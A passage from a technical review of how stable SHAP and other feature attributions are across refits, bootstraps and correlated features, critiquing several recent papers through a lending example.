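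In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a simpler design with two separate comparisons. They trained a model five times with different seeds while keeping the explainer's settings fixed, then explained one trained model with five different samples of 100 reference cases. They did this on four tabular datasets with five types of model.

On the two small datasets, with 392 and 988 cases, changing the model seed generally caused more disagreement than changing the reference sample. The reverse was true on the two large datasets, with about 45,000 cases each. This may be because retrained models differ less when they have more training data, while a sample of 100 reference cases is equally noisy for any dataset.

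Because the two comparisons were separate, they can't show how much each source contributes to total variance. Neither redrew the training data, so they don't show how training on different borrowers would change the attributions. The explainer comparison also mixes two sources of variation, because Kernel SHAP samples subsets of features as well as reference cases. When there were too many subsets to try them all, the seed didn't control which ones Kernel SHAP drew.

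### Bootstraps, subsamples and new seeds

Unlike the bootstrap, subsampling draws fewer cases than the dataset contains and draws them without replacement. Repeated train/test splits are one example. Changing the training seed leaves the data unchanged.

These methods give different spreads for the same attribution. Estimates from random subsamples of m out of n cases scatter around the full-sample estimate with a standard deviation of

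standard error × √(n/m − 1).

This is exact for an average and a good approximation for a least-squares coefficient. In the running example, C has a standard error of 0.032 and the following spreads.

| Method | Spread of C's attribution |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap | about 0.032 |
| Random halves | 0.032 |
| Repeated 80/20 splits | 0.016 |
| Training sets of tenfold cross-validation | 0.011 |
| New training seed | 0 |

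Repeated 80/20 splits show about half the spread that new data would cause, because any two training sets share most of their cases. Dividing by the square root corrects a standard deviation, but flip rates and overlap scores have no such simple correction.

Random halves have the right spread for C, but a flexible model may behave differently with half the data. The bootstrap keeps the full sample size but duplicates some cases. If the software splits the drawn cases for tuning, copies of one loan can land on both sides of the split and make the model look better than it is. Either method can also leave a rare feature out of the sample entirely.

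In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) used 100 random train/test splits per dataset and refitted the model each time. They compared global feature rankings from 14 methods, including lasso coefficients, permutation importance and Shapley values. One of their measures was average overlap, which is the mean share of features that two rankings have in common in the top 1, the top 2 and so on up to the top k.

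The rankings were often unstable and clearly less stable than the models' predictions. No method was the most stable in every case, although on one DNA dataset, permutation importance with a random forest had an average overlap above 0.9 while every other method stayed below 0.3.

More accurate models generally didn't have more stable rankings. When Gan and colleagues plotted stability against accuracy within each dataset, most of the fitted lines were flat, and only two datasets had a significant slope. A lender therefore can't assume that an accurate model's list of reasons would stay the same after a refit. For methods that score single cases, such as Shapley values, the study summed the scores over the training set, so each split changed both the model and the cases explained. The results don't separate these two effects.

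*RoSHAP* uses the bootstrap and explains the cases that each sample leaves out. It adds up a feature's absolute SHAP values in every run and combines the totals into one score:

score = (1 − P₀) × m² / s.

P₀ is the share of runs in which the total is zero, m is the median of the non-zero totals, and s is the standard deviation of the totals. A feature scores well if models use it often, heavily and consistently.

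The main test was a simulation with 600 cases and 1,000 features, only ten of which carried signal. Eight of the ten ranked in the top 12 with either 1,000 or ten bootstrap runs, but the lowest ranked 85th with 1,000 runs and 317th with ten. A single SHAP run put four true features in the first four places but gave the strongest of the ten a score of zero. These results are good evidence for repeating the analysis, at least when features far outnumber cases.

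The case for using only ten runs is weaker. It relies on a proof that the totals are roughly normally distributed. The proof assumes that a feature's attributions for different cases are independent, but one model produces all the attributions in a run, so if a refit drops a feature, all its attributions fall to zero together. The paper reports that another condition of the proof failed on a leukaemia dataset with 72 patients, because a few patients dominated the variance. Even if the totals were exactly normal, a standard deviation estimated from ten runs would have a typical error of about 24%.

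The single score also doesn't show why a feature ranks where it does. A feature with a median of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 4, as does one with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The second feature is far steadier, so a report should list the median and standard deviation in separate columns. The published framework covers variation from the data and leaves randomness in training to future work.

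### Measures of agreement on one small table

The attributions below are invented but typical of refits in the running example. They are ranked by absolute size, with 1 as the largest.

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Coefficient of variation | Sign agreement | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 5 of 5 | 2–4 |
| B | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 5 of 5 | 1–4 |
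| C | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 5 of 5 | 2–3 |
| D | 1.30 | 0.80 | 1.60 | −0.10 | 1.40 | 0.68 | 4 of 5 | 1–4 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. It suits attributions well away from zero. In a contrast, a feature on which the applicant and the foil hardly differ has a mean attribution near zero, so its coefficient of variation can be very large even if the attribution barely varies.

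Sign agreement is the share of runs with the more common sign. The rank interval here is the full range of ranks over five runs. With hundreds of runs, analysts usually drop the most extreme 2.5% at each end to get a 95% interval.

Other measures compare two runs at a time. For d features without ties, Spearman's correlation equals 1 − 6Σg² / (d(d² − 1)), where g is the gap between a feature's ranks in the two runs. Kendall's correlation is the share of feature pairs that the two runs order the same way minus the share they order differently. Both range from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The top-k Jaccard index is the overlap measure from the CLIMAX test, applied to the k highest-ranked features.

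Run 1 ranks the features D, A, C, B, and run 2 ranks them D, B, C, A. The rank gaps are 2 for A, 2 for B and 0 for the others, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 48/60 = 0.20. Three of the six feature pairs are in the same order in both runs, so Kendall's correlation is zero.

| Measure | Runs 1 and 2 | Average over all ten pairs of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
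| Top-2 Jaccard | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Top-3 Jaccard | 0.50 | 0.65 |

A single number for the whole ranking can hide differences between runs and between features. Without run 4, in which D's attribution collapsed, the average Kendall correlation would be 0.50. C has by far the steadiest attribution, and its rank changes only in run 4, when D falls from first place to last.

Researchers have built similar measures for particular methods. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) proposed two indices for comparing repeated LIME calls on one fixed model and case. One averages the share of selected features that two calls have in common, and the other tests whether the coefficients agree. Two lists of five features with four in common score 0.80 on the first index but 0.67 on the Jaccard index, so overlap scores from different papers may not be comparable.

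### The flip rate and its error

The flip rate compares how two named features rank against each other across runs. A ranks above B in runs 1, 3 and 5 and below it in runs 2 and 4, so their flip rate is 2/5, or 0.4. This measure answers the applicant's likely question of whether the lender would have named a different main reason.

The flip rate is not the chance that two runs disagree. If a share q of runs gives the minority order, two independent runs disagree when the first gives the minority order and the second the majority order, or the other way round. The probability is

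q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

For q = 0.4 this is 0.48, and for q = 0.1 it is 0.18. A small flip rate therefore almost doubles when a paper reports it as disagreement between pairs of runs. In the table, A and B change order in six of the ten pairs of runs, or 0.60. This is higher than 0.48 because each pair compares two different runs from a small set, which raises the figure by a factor of n/(n − 1), here 5/4.

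With R independent runs, the standard error of an estimated flip rate is √(q(1 − q)/R), where q is the true rate. For 100 runs it is 0.05 when q is 0.5 and 0.03 when q is 0.1, so the 95% margins are about ±0.10 and ±0.06. If no flip occurs in 100 runs, the true rate could still be about 3%. Five runs are far too few, because two features that are equally likely to rank in either order will show no flip in one out of 16 such tests. Adding runs reduces this error but doesn't make up for having too few borrowers.

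*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) measures how well the attributions of two features separate. Conti, Parafita and Brando estimate the distribution of each feature's attributions over repeated runs, then divide the area the two curves share by the total area they cover. They subtract the result from 1 to get a distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A ranking is "k-stable" if k is the largest number for which the top k features all lie at least 0.9 apart.

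This threshold can be converted into a flip rate. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the distance reaches 0.9 when the means are 2.67 standard deviations apart. If the features' errors are independent, such a pair flips in about 3% of runs. If the errors have a correlation of −0.95, like those of A and B in refits, it flips in about 9%. The flip rate reflects this correlation, but the distance does not, because it is calculated from each feature's distribution separately.

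Conti and colleagues ran each explainer 50 times on 50 cases from each of four datasets, always with a fixed model. For random forests, SHAP was at least as k-stable as LIME on 74% to 100% of the cases, depending on the dataset. On two datasets its attributions were practically identical in every run, so SHAP had little sampling noise at these settings, but the order of its attributions could still change after a refit. As the paper acknowledges, an explainer that always returned the same arbitrary numbers would get a perfect score, provided the numbers all differed.

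### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) reports large changes in magnitude but almost unchanged rankings. Patel trained a random forest on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then froze it. Six versions of the data replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age bin, using three, five or ten bins that were either equally wide or held about the same number of people.

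Patel explained predictions for the same 120 people in every version and measured a noise floor by rerunning the explainers with new seeds on the original ages. In all six versions, binning changed age's SHAP attribution by more than the noise floor, by a factor of 2.4 to 59. But it barely changed the feature rankings. The median Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings never fell below 0.979, and the median overlap of the top three features was 1.00.

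The change was 59 times the noise floor, but the floor was only 0.00036, so the attribution moved by about 0.02 on the scale of predicted probability. Taking more samples would lower the floor and raise the ratio even if the attribution changed by the same amount. The rank correlation had little room to fall because binning altered only one of the 12 features. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of 12 features gives a correlation of 0.993, and moving one feature past two others gives 0.979.

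The SHAP values changed because the model received a different age, not because of random variation. Patel proves that explaining the model through the bins is the same as explaining it for a person with the binned age. The experiment tests a data preparation choice on one model.

Comparing LIME's results with the noise floor changed the conclusion, because binning moved age's coefficient by more than the floor in only two of the six versions. Two LIME runs on unchanged data had a median rank correlation of 0.944, lower than the 0.986 or more between original and binned data. The comparisons with binned data used the same seed on both sides, which cancelled much of LIME's sampling noise, so their higher correlations don't mean that binning makes LIME more stable.

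Hwang and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with small changes in magnitude and large changes in ranking. They measured changes in magnitude with the Euclidean distance between two attribution lists. In their main results, with 100 reference cases, this distance exceeded its threshold in roughly 0% of comparisons. However, for a neural network that predicts serious loan delinquency from ten features, the top three features changed in 49% of comparisons between two runs, and the top feature changed in 43%.

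The distance threshold was more lenient than the top-three threshold. It came from a model that divides a fixed total of attribution among the features at random, and for ten features it is about 0.125. On the delinquency data, the average distance between a run with 100 reference cases and one with the full training data was only 0.006 to 0.010. The top-three threshold counted any change in the set. The 0% therefore reflects a lenient threshold, and the 49% includes many swaps between features with almost equal attributions.

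The right measure depends on how people will use the result. A lender that states four reasons for its decision should measure the overlap of the top four features and the flip rate between the fourth and fifth. Someone who wants to know how many points an applicant lost because of income needs the standard deviation of the income attribution.

Hwang and colleagues also tested ways to reduce the disagreement. Using 1,600 reference cases instead of 100 reduced the 49% to 19%. Conditional removal helped somewhat on a diabetes dataset, where two runs agreed on the top three features in 84% of comparisons, compared with 77% for marginal removal. Replacing the reference data with 100 cluster centres made repeated runs agree closely, but on a different result from the one the full reference data gave. For a decision tree on the delinquency data, the top three features differed from those of the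 full reference in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for a random sample of 100 cases.

Their report on one German loan applicant is a good model for presenting such results. The network gave the applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Over five runs, savings ranked between 1st and 4th, credit history between 3rd and 11th, and the number of existing credits between 2nd and 11th. No feature reached the top three in at least four runs, compared with three features for the median applicant, so the runs did not reliably identify the main reasons for this confident prediction.

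### Two clinical papers that bootstrapped SHAP rankings

Mondaca Urrutia, Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers*, predicted slow gait, weak grip or poor balance in 1,961 Mexican adults. They refitted a logistic regression with 20 features on 1,000 bootstrap samples. A linear model's SHAP values can be computed exactly from its coefficients, as w_j(x_j − r_j), so the explainer added no noise. The bootstrap redrew the training data, which is necessary to support a claim that the attributions hold for similar people.

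Age ranked first throughout its 95% interval. The interval was 2 to 7 for sex and 2 to 6 for height. Body mass index ranked 12th, but its interval ran from 8 to 20, so the data can't show whether it matters more or less than most of the other minor features. A table with only the point ranking would have omitted this uncertainty.

The paper also reports a Kendall's W of 0.95 across 50 cross-validation models. W measures the agreement among many rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, and with 50 rankings it almost equals the average Spearman correlation between them. Each training set contained 90% of the participants, so by the subsampling formula the attributions spread only about a third as much as they would with new participants. W can therefore be high even though the bootstrap intervals are wide, and the intervals are the better guide to how stable the attributions are.

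Mondaca Urrutia and colleagues explained a more strongly regularised model instead of the one that predicted best, because it shares credit more evenly among correlated features. The more regularised model predicted almost as well, but the rank intervals apply to that model and might have been wider for the best-predicting one.

Coppola, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia*, studied 206 children, 42 of whom needed oxygen. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from 165 training cases and computed SHAP values for their best model, a support vector machine. The steps they list don't include refitting the model. If it stayed fixed, they varied only the cases being explained and any random sampling in the explainer, so the test could not show whether training on a different group of children would have changed the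 feature ranking.

They counted a feature as stable if it ranked in the top ten in at least 90% of samples, had a coefficient of variation below 30%, and kept the same direction in at least 85% of samples. The five leading features easily met all three criteria, ranking in the top five in 98 to 100 samples, with coefficients of variation between 12% and 18% and the same direction in 94% to 99% of samples.

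These thresholds barely constrain the order of the features. A feature could move between 1st and 10th place from one sample to the next and still pass the first criterion. Even the stricter result for the top five doesn't show that C-reactive protein, which the paper calls the most influential predictor, reliably ranked above the second feature. Showing that would require a flip rate or rank intervals.

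Two of the five features are the percentage of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes. They carry much of the same information, so a refitted model could shift credit from one to the other. Coppola and colleagues kept the model fixed, so neither their thresholds nor their 100 samples could have revealed such a shift.

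## Correlated features: how credit moves between them and what to report

Least squares shows how far a refit can move credit between correlated features such as the pneumonia study's two neutrophil measures. For two standardised features with correlation r, n cases and noise with standard deviation s, each coefficient has variance

s² / (n(1 − r²)).

The errors in the two coefficients have correlation −r. If the estimate for A comes out too high, the estimate for B usually comes out too low, because the data determine their joint effect much better than the effect of either one alone. Combining the variances with the covariance gives

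Var(A + B) = 2s² / (n(1 + r))

Var(A − B) = 2s² / (n(1 − r)).

With 1,000 cases and s = 1, as in the running example, the standard errors are:

| Correlation | A or B alone | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.45 |

At the running example's correlation of 0.95, the lender knows the combined coefficient of A and B as precisely as the coefficient of C, but knows the difference between A's and B's coefficients only to within about 0.20. The lender can hardly tell from prediction error which split is right. Using coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.5 and 0.5 raises the expected squared error by only 0.2² × 2(1 − r) = 0.004, compared with a noise variance of 1. This is an example of the Rashomon effect, in which many models predict about equally well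 but use the features differently.

The choice of foil determines which of these errors matters. If the applicant is one standard deviation above the foil on both A and B, the two features together contribute 1.00, with a standard error of 0.03. If the applicant is one above on A and one below on B, the features together contribute 0, with a standard error of 0.20. The second total is unstable because the data contain almost no pairs of applicants who differ this much in opposite directions. If A and B are normally distributed, such pairs make up fewer than one in 100,000.

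A and B also swap places more often when their true effects are similar. The flip rate is Φ(−gap / standard error), where the gap is the difference between the true coefficients and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With true coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4, the flip rate is 16% at a correlation of 0.95 and practically zero at a correlation of 0. With equal coefficients, it is 50% at any correlation and for any number of loans. For example, A and C have equal coefficients and swap places in half of all refits, even though they are uncorrelated. Higher correlation makes flips common over a wider range of gaps.

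### How different models divide the credit

The lasso is least squares with a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients, which sets some of them to exactly zero. It can keep more than one feature from a correlated group, contrary to Caraker and colleagues' claim that it keeps only one at any positive correlation. In the running example, while A and B are both in the model, a penalty of strength λ lowers each coefficient by λ/(1 + r), so the difference between them stays the same. A penalty just strong enough to drop C (λ = 0.5, with the squared error divided by 2n) lowers the coefficients of A and B to about 0.24 on average and still keeps both features in about 98% of samples. At a correlation of 0.99, it would drop one of the two, chosen by chance, in about a quarter of samples.

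Ridge regression penalises squared coefficients instead, which pulls the coefficients of A and B towards each other. The swings in credit become smaller, but the ranking of A and B flips just as often, because shrinking a difference doesn't change its sign.

Boosted trees are more complicated because the model builds them one after another, each to correct the errors that remain. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes how this can concentrate credit on one feature:

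1. A and B offer almost the same improvement for the first split, so a chance difference decides between them. Suppose A wins.
2. The first tree removes part of the signal that A and B share from the remaining errors.
3. Both features are now less useful, but the remaining errors slightly favour A, so later trees choose A more often.
4. Over many trees this small advantage accumulates, and SHAP gives A more credit than B.

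The paper tested this on simulated data with a group of five equally important features, correlated at 0.9. In a single model, the top feature's share of the group's credit grew steadily with the number of trees, which supports the idea that sequential training concentrates credit. The share stayed flat when the same number of trees was split across independent models and their attributions were averaged. This is weaker evidence for the third step, because averaging would even out the credit regardless of why each model favoured one feature.

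The effect is also smaller than the theory suggests. Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of 1/(1 − r²) between splits on the first feature chosen and splits on any other feature in its group, which is about 10 at a correlation of 0.95. In their simulations, the ratio was 2.2 for trees with a single split, 1.3 for trees three levels deep and 2.6 for trees ten levels deep. The formula assumes that a split captures all of a feature's signal, but a single split captures only part of it.

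A random forest grows each tree independently on its own bootstrap sample, so one tree's errors don't carry over to another. Caraker and colleagues argue informally that credit within a group evens out as the forest grows. But if A happens to follow the outcome slightly better than B in the lender's 1,000 loans, most trees will reflect that difference, and adding more trees won't remove it. When the credit is almost even, a tiny change is enough to reverse the order of the features.

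In neural networks, the random starting weights can decide which of two similar inputs the network comes to rely on. The paper offers no formula for this case, but it includes a test on a dataset of 569 breast tumours with 30 measurements each. Across 20 networks, 380 of the 435 pairs of features had a flip rate above 10%. With a single fixed network and 20 different samples of 50 reference cases for Kernel SHAP, only 47 pairs exceeded 10%. Most of the flips therefore came from differences between the networks rather than from the explainer.

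### The impossibility theorem

The Attribution Impossibility theorem concerns three properties of a feature ranking. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places A above B whenever the model's attribution for A is larger. It is stable if it is the same for every model the training procedure could produce, and complete if it orders every pair of features. The theorem's premise is that for any two features in a correlated group, some model gives the first a larger attribution and another model gives the second a larger one. The proof takes four lines:

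1. Take features A and B, a model f in which A has the larger attribution, and a model g in which B does.
2. Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it orders A and B. Say it places A above B; otherwise, swap the names of the features and the models.
3. Because it is stable, it also places A above B for g.
4. Because it is faithful to g, it must place B above A, which is a contradiction.

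Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof with Lean, software that checks every logical step. The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from its premise, because no single ranking can match two models that disagree about the order of two features. The proof never uses correlation or Shapley values, and it applies equally to a pair whose order flips in half of all runs and a pair whose order flips once in a million.

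Showing that training produces both orders requires a separate argument, which the paper gives for features that are interchangeable in the data. If the training procedure is also symmetric between them and never produces an exact tie, each order must occur in half of all runs. Switching to conditional removal doesn't help in this case either.

Real features are rarely so symmetrical, and the paper's own data contradict the abstract's claim that for collinear pairs "ranking reduces to a coin flip". Two of the tumour measurements, mean area and mean concave points, have a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2%. In a set of 32,581 loans, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable, because one feature in each pair clearly mattered more.

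### How often correlated features flip

The paper's best-known example is a pair of tumour measurements, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", which describe the largest cell nuclei in a sample and have a correlation of 0.98. Their reported flip rate across 50 boosted tree models was 48%. The paper uses "flip rate" both for the share of models with the minority ranking and for the share of model pairs that disagree. If 48% of pairs disagree, the minority share is about 40%. Either way, a single model's ranking of these two features is close to arbitrary.

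Each of the 50 models had its own split into training and test data, and SHAP was used to explain the test cases, so the model, the training data and the explained cases all changed together. As a control, Caraker and colleagues fixed both the training and test sets and changed only the seed, which reduced the number of pairs with a flip rate above 10% from 162 to 102 out of 435.

They attribute about 63% of the instability to randomness in the model and the rest to changes in the test cases. But the 63% is a ratio of counts (102/162), not a share of variance, and the control froze the training data as well as the test cases. The result does show that changing the seed alone can reorder many features.

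The survey covered 77 public datasets. For each dataset, 20 boosted models were trained with different seeds, and every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5 was checked. Such pairs occurred in 71 datasets. In 52 of the 77 datasets (68%), at least one pair had a flip rate above 10%, which means at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the majority.

One such pair is enough for a dataset to count as unstable, even if neither feature matters much. Datasets with more features have more pairs, so they have more chances to qualify. Instability was found in 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% of those with 20 or more.

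The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound because a test with 20 models detects a pair with a true flip rate of 10% only about a third of the time. But chance can also inflate the figure. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% crosses the threshold in 7.5% of tests, so a dataset with 20 such independent pairs would count as unstable 79% of the time. The survey also left out uncorrelated pairs, so it can't show how much of the instability is due to correlation.

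A simulation of credit refusals is closer to the lender's problem. With five income features correlated at 0.7, the main reason for refusal differed among 25 models for 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants. That figure may include applicants whose main reason differed in only one model, so the chance that one refit would change an applicant's main reason could be much lower than 43%.

### Why a significant gap does not make a ranking reliable

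To identify unreliable pairs, Caraker and colleagues propose training M models and calculating the difference between the two features' attributions in each one. The test statistic is

Z = |mean difference| / (standard deviation / √M).

They consider the ranking stable if Z is at least 1.96 and state that the flip rate is then at most about 2.5%. That bound is inconsistent with their own formula. If the differences are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a single model reverses the usual order with probability Φ(−|μ|/σ). The ratio |μ|/σ is approximately Z/√M, not Z.

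| Models | Flip rate when Z = 1.96 | Z needed for a flip rate of 10% | Z needed for a flip rate of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| 25 | 35% | 6.4 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 42% | 12.8 | 19.6 |

With 25 models, a pair can pass the test and still have a flip rate of 35%. Training more models raises Z but leaves the flip rate of a single model unchanged, so the threshold becomes easier to pass even though no single model's ranking is more reliable. A Z above 1.96 is evidence that the average gap isn't zero, which is useful for ranking averages over many models, but the lender's applicant receives an explanation from one model.

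The flip-rate formula mostly fits the paper's data on 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, except for pairs with |μ|/σ below 0.5. For those pairs, it predicted an average flip rate of 40%, but the actual average was 18%. A pair that just passes the test with 25 models falls in this range, so its flip rate may be nearer 18% than 35%. Even 18% is about seven times the stated 2.5%.

On the tumour data, Z and the flip rate had a correlation of −0.89, so pairs with a higher Z tend to flip less. But random numbers gave a correlation of −0.56, because both measures are calculated from the same attributions. Neither correlation supports a Z threshold of 1.96. Anyone who has already trained the models can report the flip rate directly.

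### Group totals and ties

The simplest remedy is to add up the attributions of a correlated group within each run, then report the total and its spread. For the applicant who exceeds the foil on both A and B, this gives one attribution with a standard error of 0.03 instead of two with standard errors of 0.10. Caraker and colleagues recommend also stating the flip rate within the group and describing its members as interchangeable. But the applicant no longer learns whether income or savings mattered more. Calling them interchangeable can also mislead, because an applicant may find it much easier to raise savings than income.

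A total is not stable for every contrast, as we saw with the applicant who had higher A and lower B. Ranking by totals also favours large groups. In the running example, A and B together outrank C only because there are two of them.

In a nonlinear model, the analyst must also decide how to define a group's total. Suppose a rule gives one point only to applicants who have all three of its features, and we compare such an applicant with a foil that has none. Each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the first two add up to 2/3. If we instead combine those two into a single feature before computing Shapley values, there are only two players and the group's value is 1/2. Each value is correct under its own definition, so the report should state which definition it uses.

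Ranking two features whenever their bootstrap flip rate is below 10%, and calling them tied otherwise, ranks equal features too often. Suppose A and B have equal true effects but the lender's fit gives 0.6 and 0.4. The bootstrap differences centre on 0.2 with a standard error of 0.2, so the flip rate is 16%, even though refitting on new loans would reverse the order half the time. Across many datasets, the flip rate for two equal features is spread evenly between 0 and 50%, so it falls below 10% in one dataset out of five and below 2.5% in one out of 20. A cut-off of 2.5% is therefore safer, though it produces more ties.

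Caraker and colleagues tested a similar approach that ranks two features only if their confidence intervals don't overlap. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, it had a flip rate of 3.1%, compared with 18.7% for single models, but it ranked only about 22 of 40 pairs.

### Averaging over models

DASH, short for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP, averages each feature's absolute SHAP values over independently trained models. The simplest version changes only the random seed between models. The full version trains 200 boosted models with random settings and keeps those that predict nearly as well as the best. It then selects up to 30 of these that differ as much as possible in how they use the features, and averages their attributions.

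On the tumour data, the first-mover paper by Caraker and colleagues reports a stability score of 0.376 for the usual practice of explaining the single best model. Averaging over seeds raised the score to 0.862 and the full version raised it to 0.925, so simple averaging accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the gain. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, a single larger model with about 15,000 trees scored 0.938, below both the single best model (0.958) and either kind of averaging (0.98).

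The main drawback is having to train the extra models. Caraker and colleagues say that 25 or more models bring the flip rate below 1%, but their results for worst perimeter and worst area don't support this. The last column below applies their formula for averages, Φ(−√M × |μ|/σ), using their estimate of 0.15 for |μ|/σ for this pair.

| Models averaged | Reported flip rate | Flip rate from the formula |
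|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 44% |
| 5 | 43.8% | 37% |
| 10 | 45.2% | 32% |
| 25 | 29.8% | 23% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 14% |

The zero in the last row is not evidence of convergence. The paper trained only 50 models for this test, so every average of 50 uses the same models and gives the same result. A proper test would compare several separate sets of 50 models. By the formula, it takes about 120 models to bring the flip rate down to 5%.

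If two features are exactly equal, averaging over any number of models won't determine their order. With more models, their average attributions get closer together, but either one can still be higher, so the analyst has to report a tie.

Averaging over seeds also doesn't reduce the variation that comes from the training data. If least squares gives A 0.6 and B 0.4, 25 fits to the same loans average to the same values. Averaging over bootstrap samples gives almost the same values, because the bootstrap fits centre on the original fit.

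A more basic objection is that the average may not describe any model in use. DASH does not change the lender's deployed model. If that model lowered an applicant's score mainly because of low income, DASH might still give income and savings equal weight. That would be hard to reconcile with the CFPB's requirement that the reasons describe the factors the lender actually scored.

The lender could avoid the mismatch by deploying the average of the models. Shapley values add up across models, so the average of the signed attributions equals the attribution for the averaged score, provided the foil and the way of removing features stay the same. This equality doesn't hold for the absolute values that DASH averages.

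### When the average merges different explanations

In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2026) argues that averaging can create a "ghost explanation" that matches no trained model. EvoXplain retrains a model many times, averages the SHAP values for cases near the decision boundary in each run, and checks whether these averages form separate clusters. Bensmail trained 200 neural networks for each of five data splits on the census income task that Patel used. The explanations formed two clusters in every split, although accuracy was always about 85%.

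Capital gains had a strongly negative attribution in one cluster and a weakly negative one in the other. Two networks from different clusters gave the same person a probability of 0.500, but their attributions clearly differed. On the tumour data, the networks formed only one cluster.

These results are good evidence that explanations vary between equally accurate networks, but weaker evidence that the explanations fall into two distinct kinds. Bensmail accepts a division into clusters if its silhouette score, which compares distances within and between clusters, passes a threshold. The five scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.57, all lower than the 0.63 that points spread evenly along a line score when cut in half. EvoXplain also reported two clusters for a logistic regression whose attributions moved along a continuous curve as the penalty strength changed.

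A single cluster doesn't guarantee a stable ranking either. The tumour data gave one cluster in this test, yet 87% of feature pairs were unstable across the networks that Caraker and colleagues trained on the same data.

The objection to averaging still holds when models fall into groups. If half of them give all the credit to A and the other half give it all to B, an even split describes none of them. In the running example, however, an even split is the most typical fit. An analyst can distinguish these cases before averaging by plotting a histogram of the difference in credit between A and B across runs.

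### Scores designed for correlated groups

Another approach is to replace Shapley values with a score that treats correlated features alike. Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, propose ExCIR, which measures how consistently a feature moves in the same direction as the model's output. It subtracts a typical value from both, multiplies the two results for each case, and calculates

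score = ½ × (1 + N/D),

where N is the sum of the products and D is the sum of their absolute values. The score is 1 if the feature always moves with the output, 0 if it always moves against it, and ½ if there is no overall tendency. BlockCIR applies the same formula to a group by adding up the products of all its members. Both are cheap, because they need no retraining and only one pass through the data.

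In a test with two collinear features, both scored 0.8010. The result is stable, but the score doesn't measure how much the model uses each feature. A feature the model ignores can score highly because it is correlated with one the model uses, similar to what can happen under conditional removal. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that ExCIR measures association, not causation, and that it can miss nonlinear effects.

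ExCIR was also worse at finding the features that predictions depend on. Average accuracy using only the eight top-ranked features was 0.62 for ExCIR and between 0.73 and 0.77 for six other methods. One reason may be that ExCIR gives a score near 0 to features that strongly lower the output, which puts them at the bottom of the ranking.

BlockCIR can understate the importance of a group whose features affect the output in opposite directions. If income raises a credit score and the debt ratio lowers it, their products can cancel, leaving the group's score near ½ even though both features matter. To prevent this, an analyst would have to reverse the sign of one feature before computing the score. BlockCIR also summarises a whole dataset, so it can't explain why one applicant scored lower than another. To contrast two classes, the analyst could use the difference between their logits as the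 output.

A later paper, *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues, 2026), gives a different formula for the same score. As printed, the formula uses only the mean and spread of the feature and of the output, so it can't measure whether the two move together. Shuffling a feature's values among the cases would leave its score unchanged. A feature scores 0 whenever it and the output both have a mean of 0. The paper also redefines BlockCIR as the score of a weighted average of the group's features, so scores from the two papers aren't comparable.

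### Reporting a correlated group

For an individual decision, the most informative report combines the group total with the deployed model's own split and a measure of how easily that split could change. It should also state the correlation, the foil and what the analyst redrew. For the lender whose fit gave A 0.6 and B 0.4, it could read:

"Compared with the foil, income and savings together raised this applicant's score by 1.00 (standard error 0.03). In the model in use, the attribution is 0.60 for income and 0.40 for savings. The two features have a correlation of 0.95, and savings ranked above income in 16% of models refitted to bootstrap samples. The data therefore do not establish which feature matters more."

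## Sparse binary features and rare classes

In the running example, only three of the 1,000 borrowers have the third-party guarantee (D), and its attribution is much less certain than those of income and savings.

### Why the number of "yes" cases sets the error

Because D is independent of the rest, least squares estimates its coefficient by comparing two averages. It takes what remains of each borrower's outcome after allowing for the other features, and subtracts the average of the 997 borrowers without a guarantee from the average of the three with one. If p is the prevalence, the variance of this difference is

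s²/(np) + s²/(n(1 − p)) = s²/(np(1 − p)).

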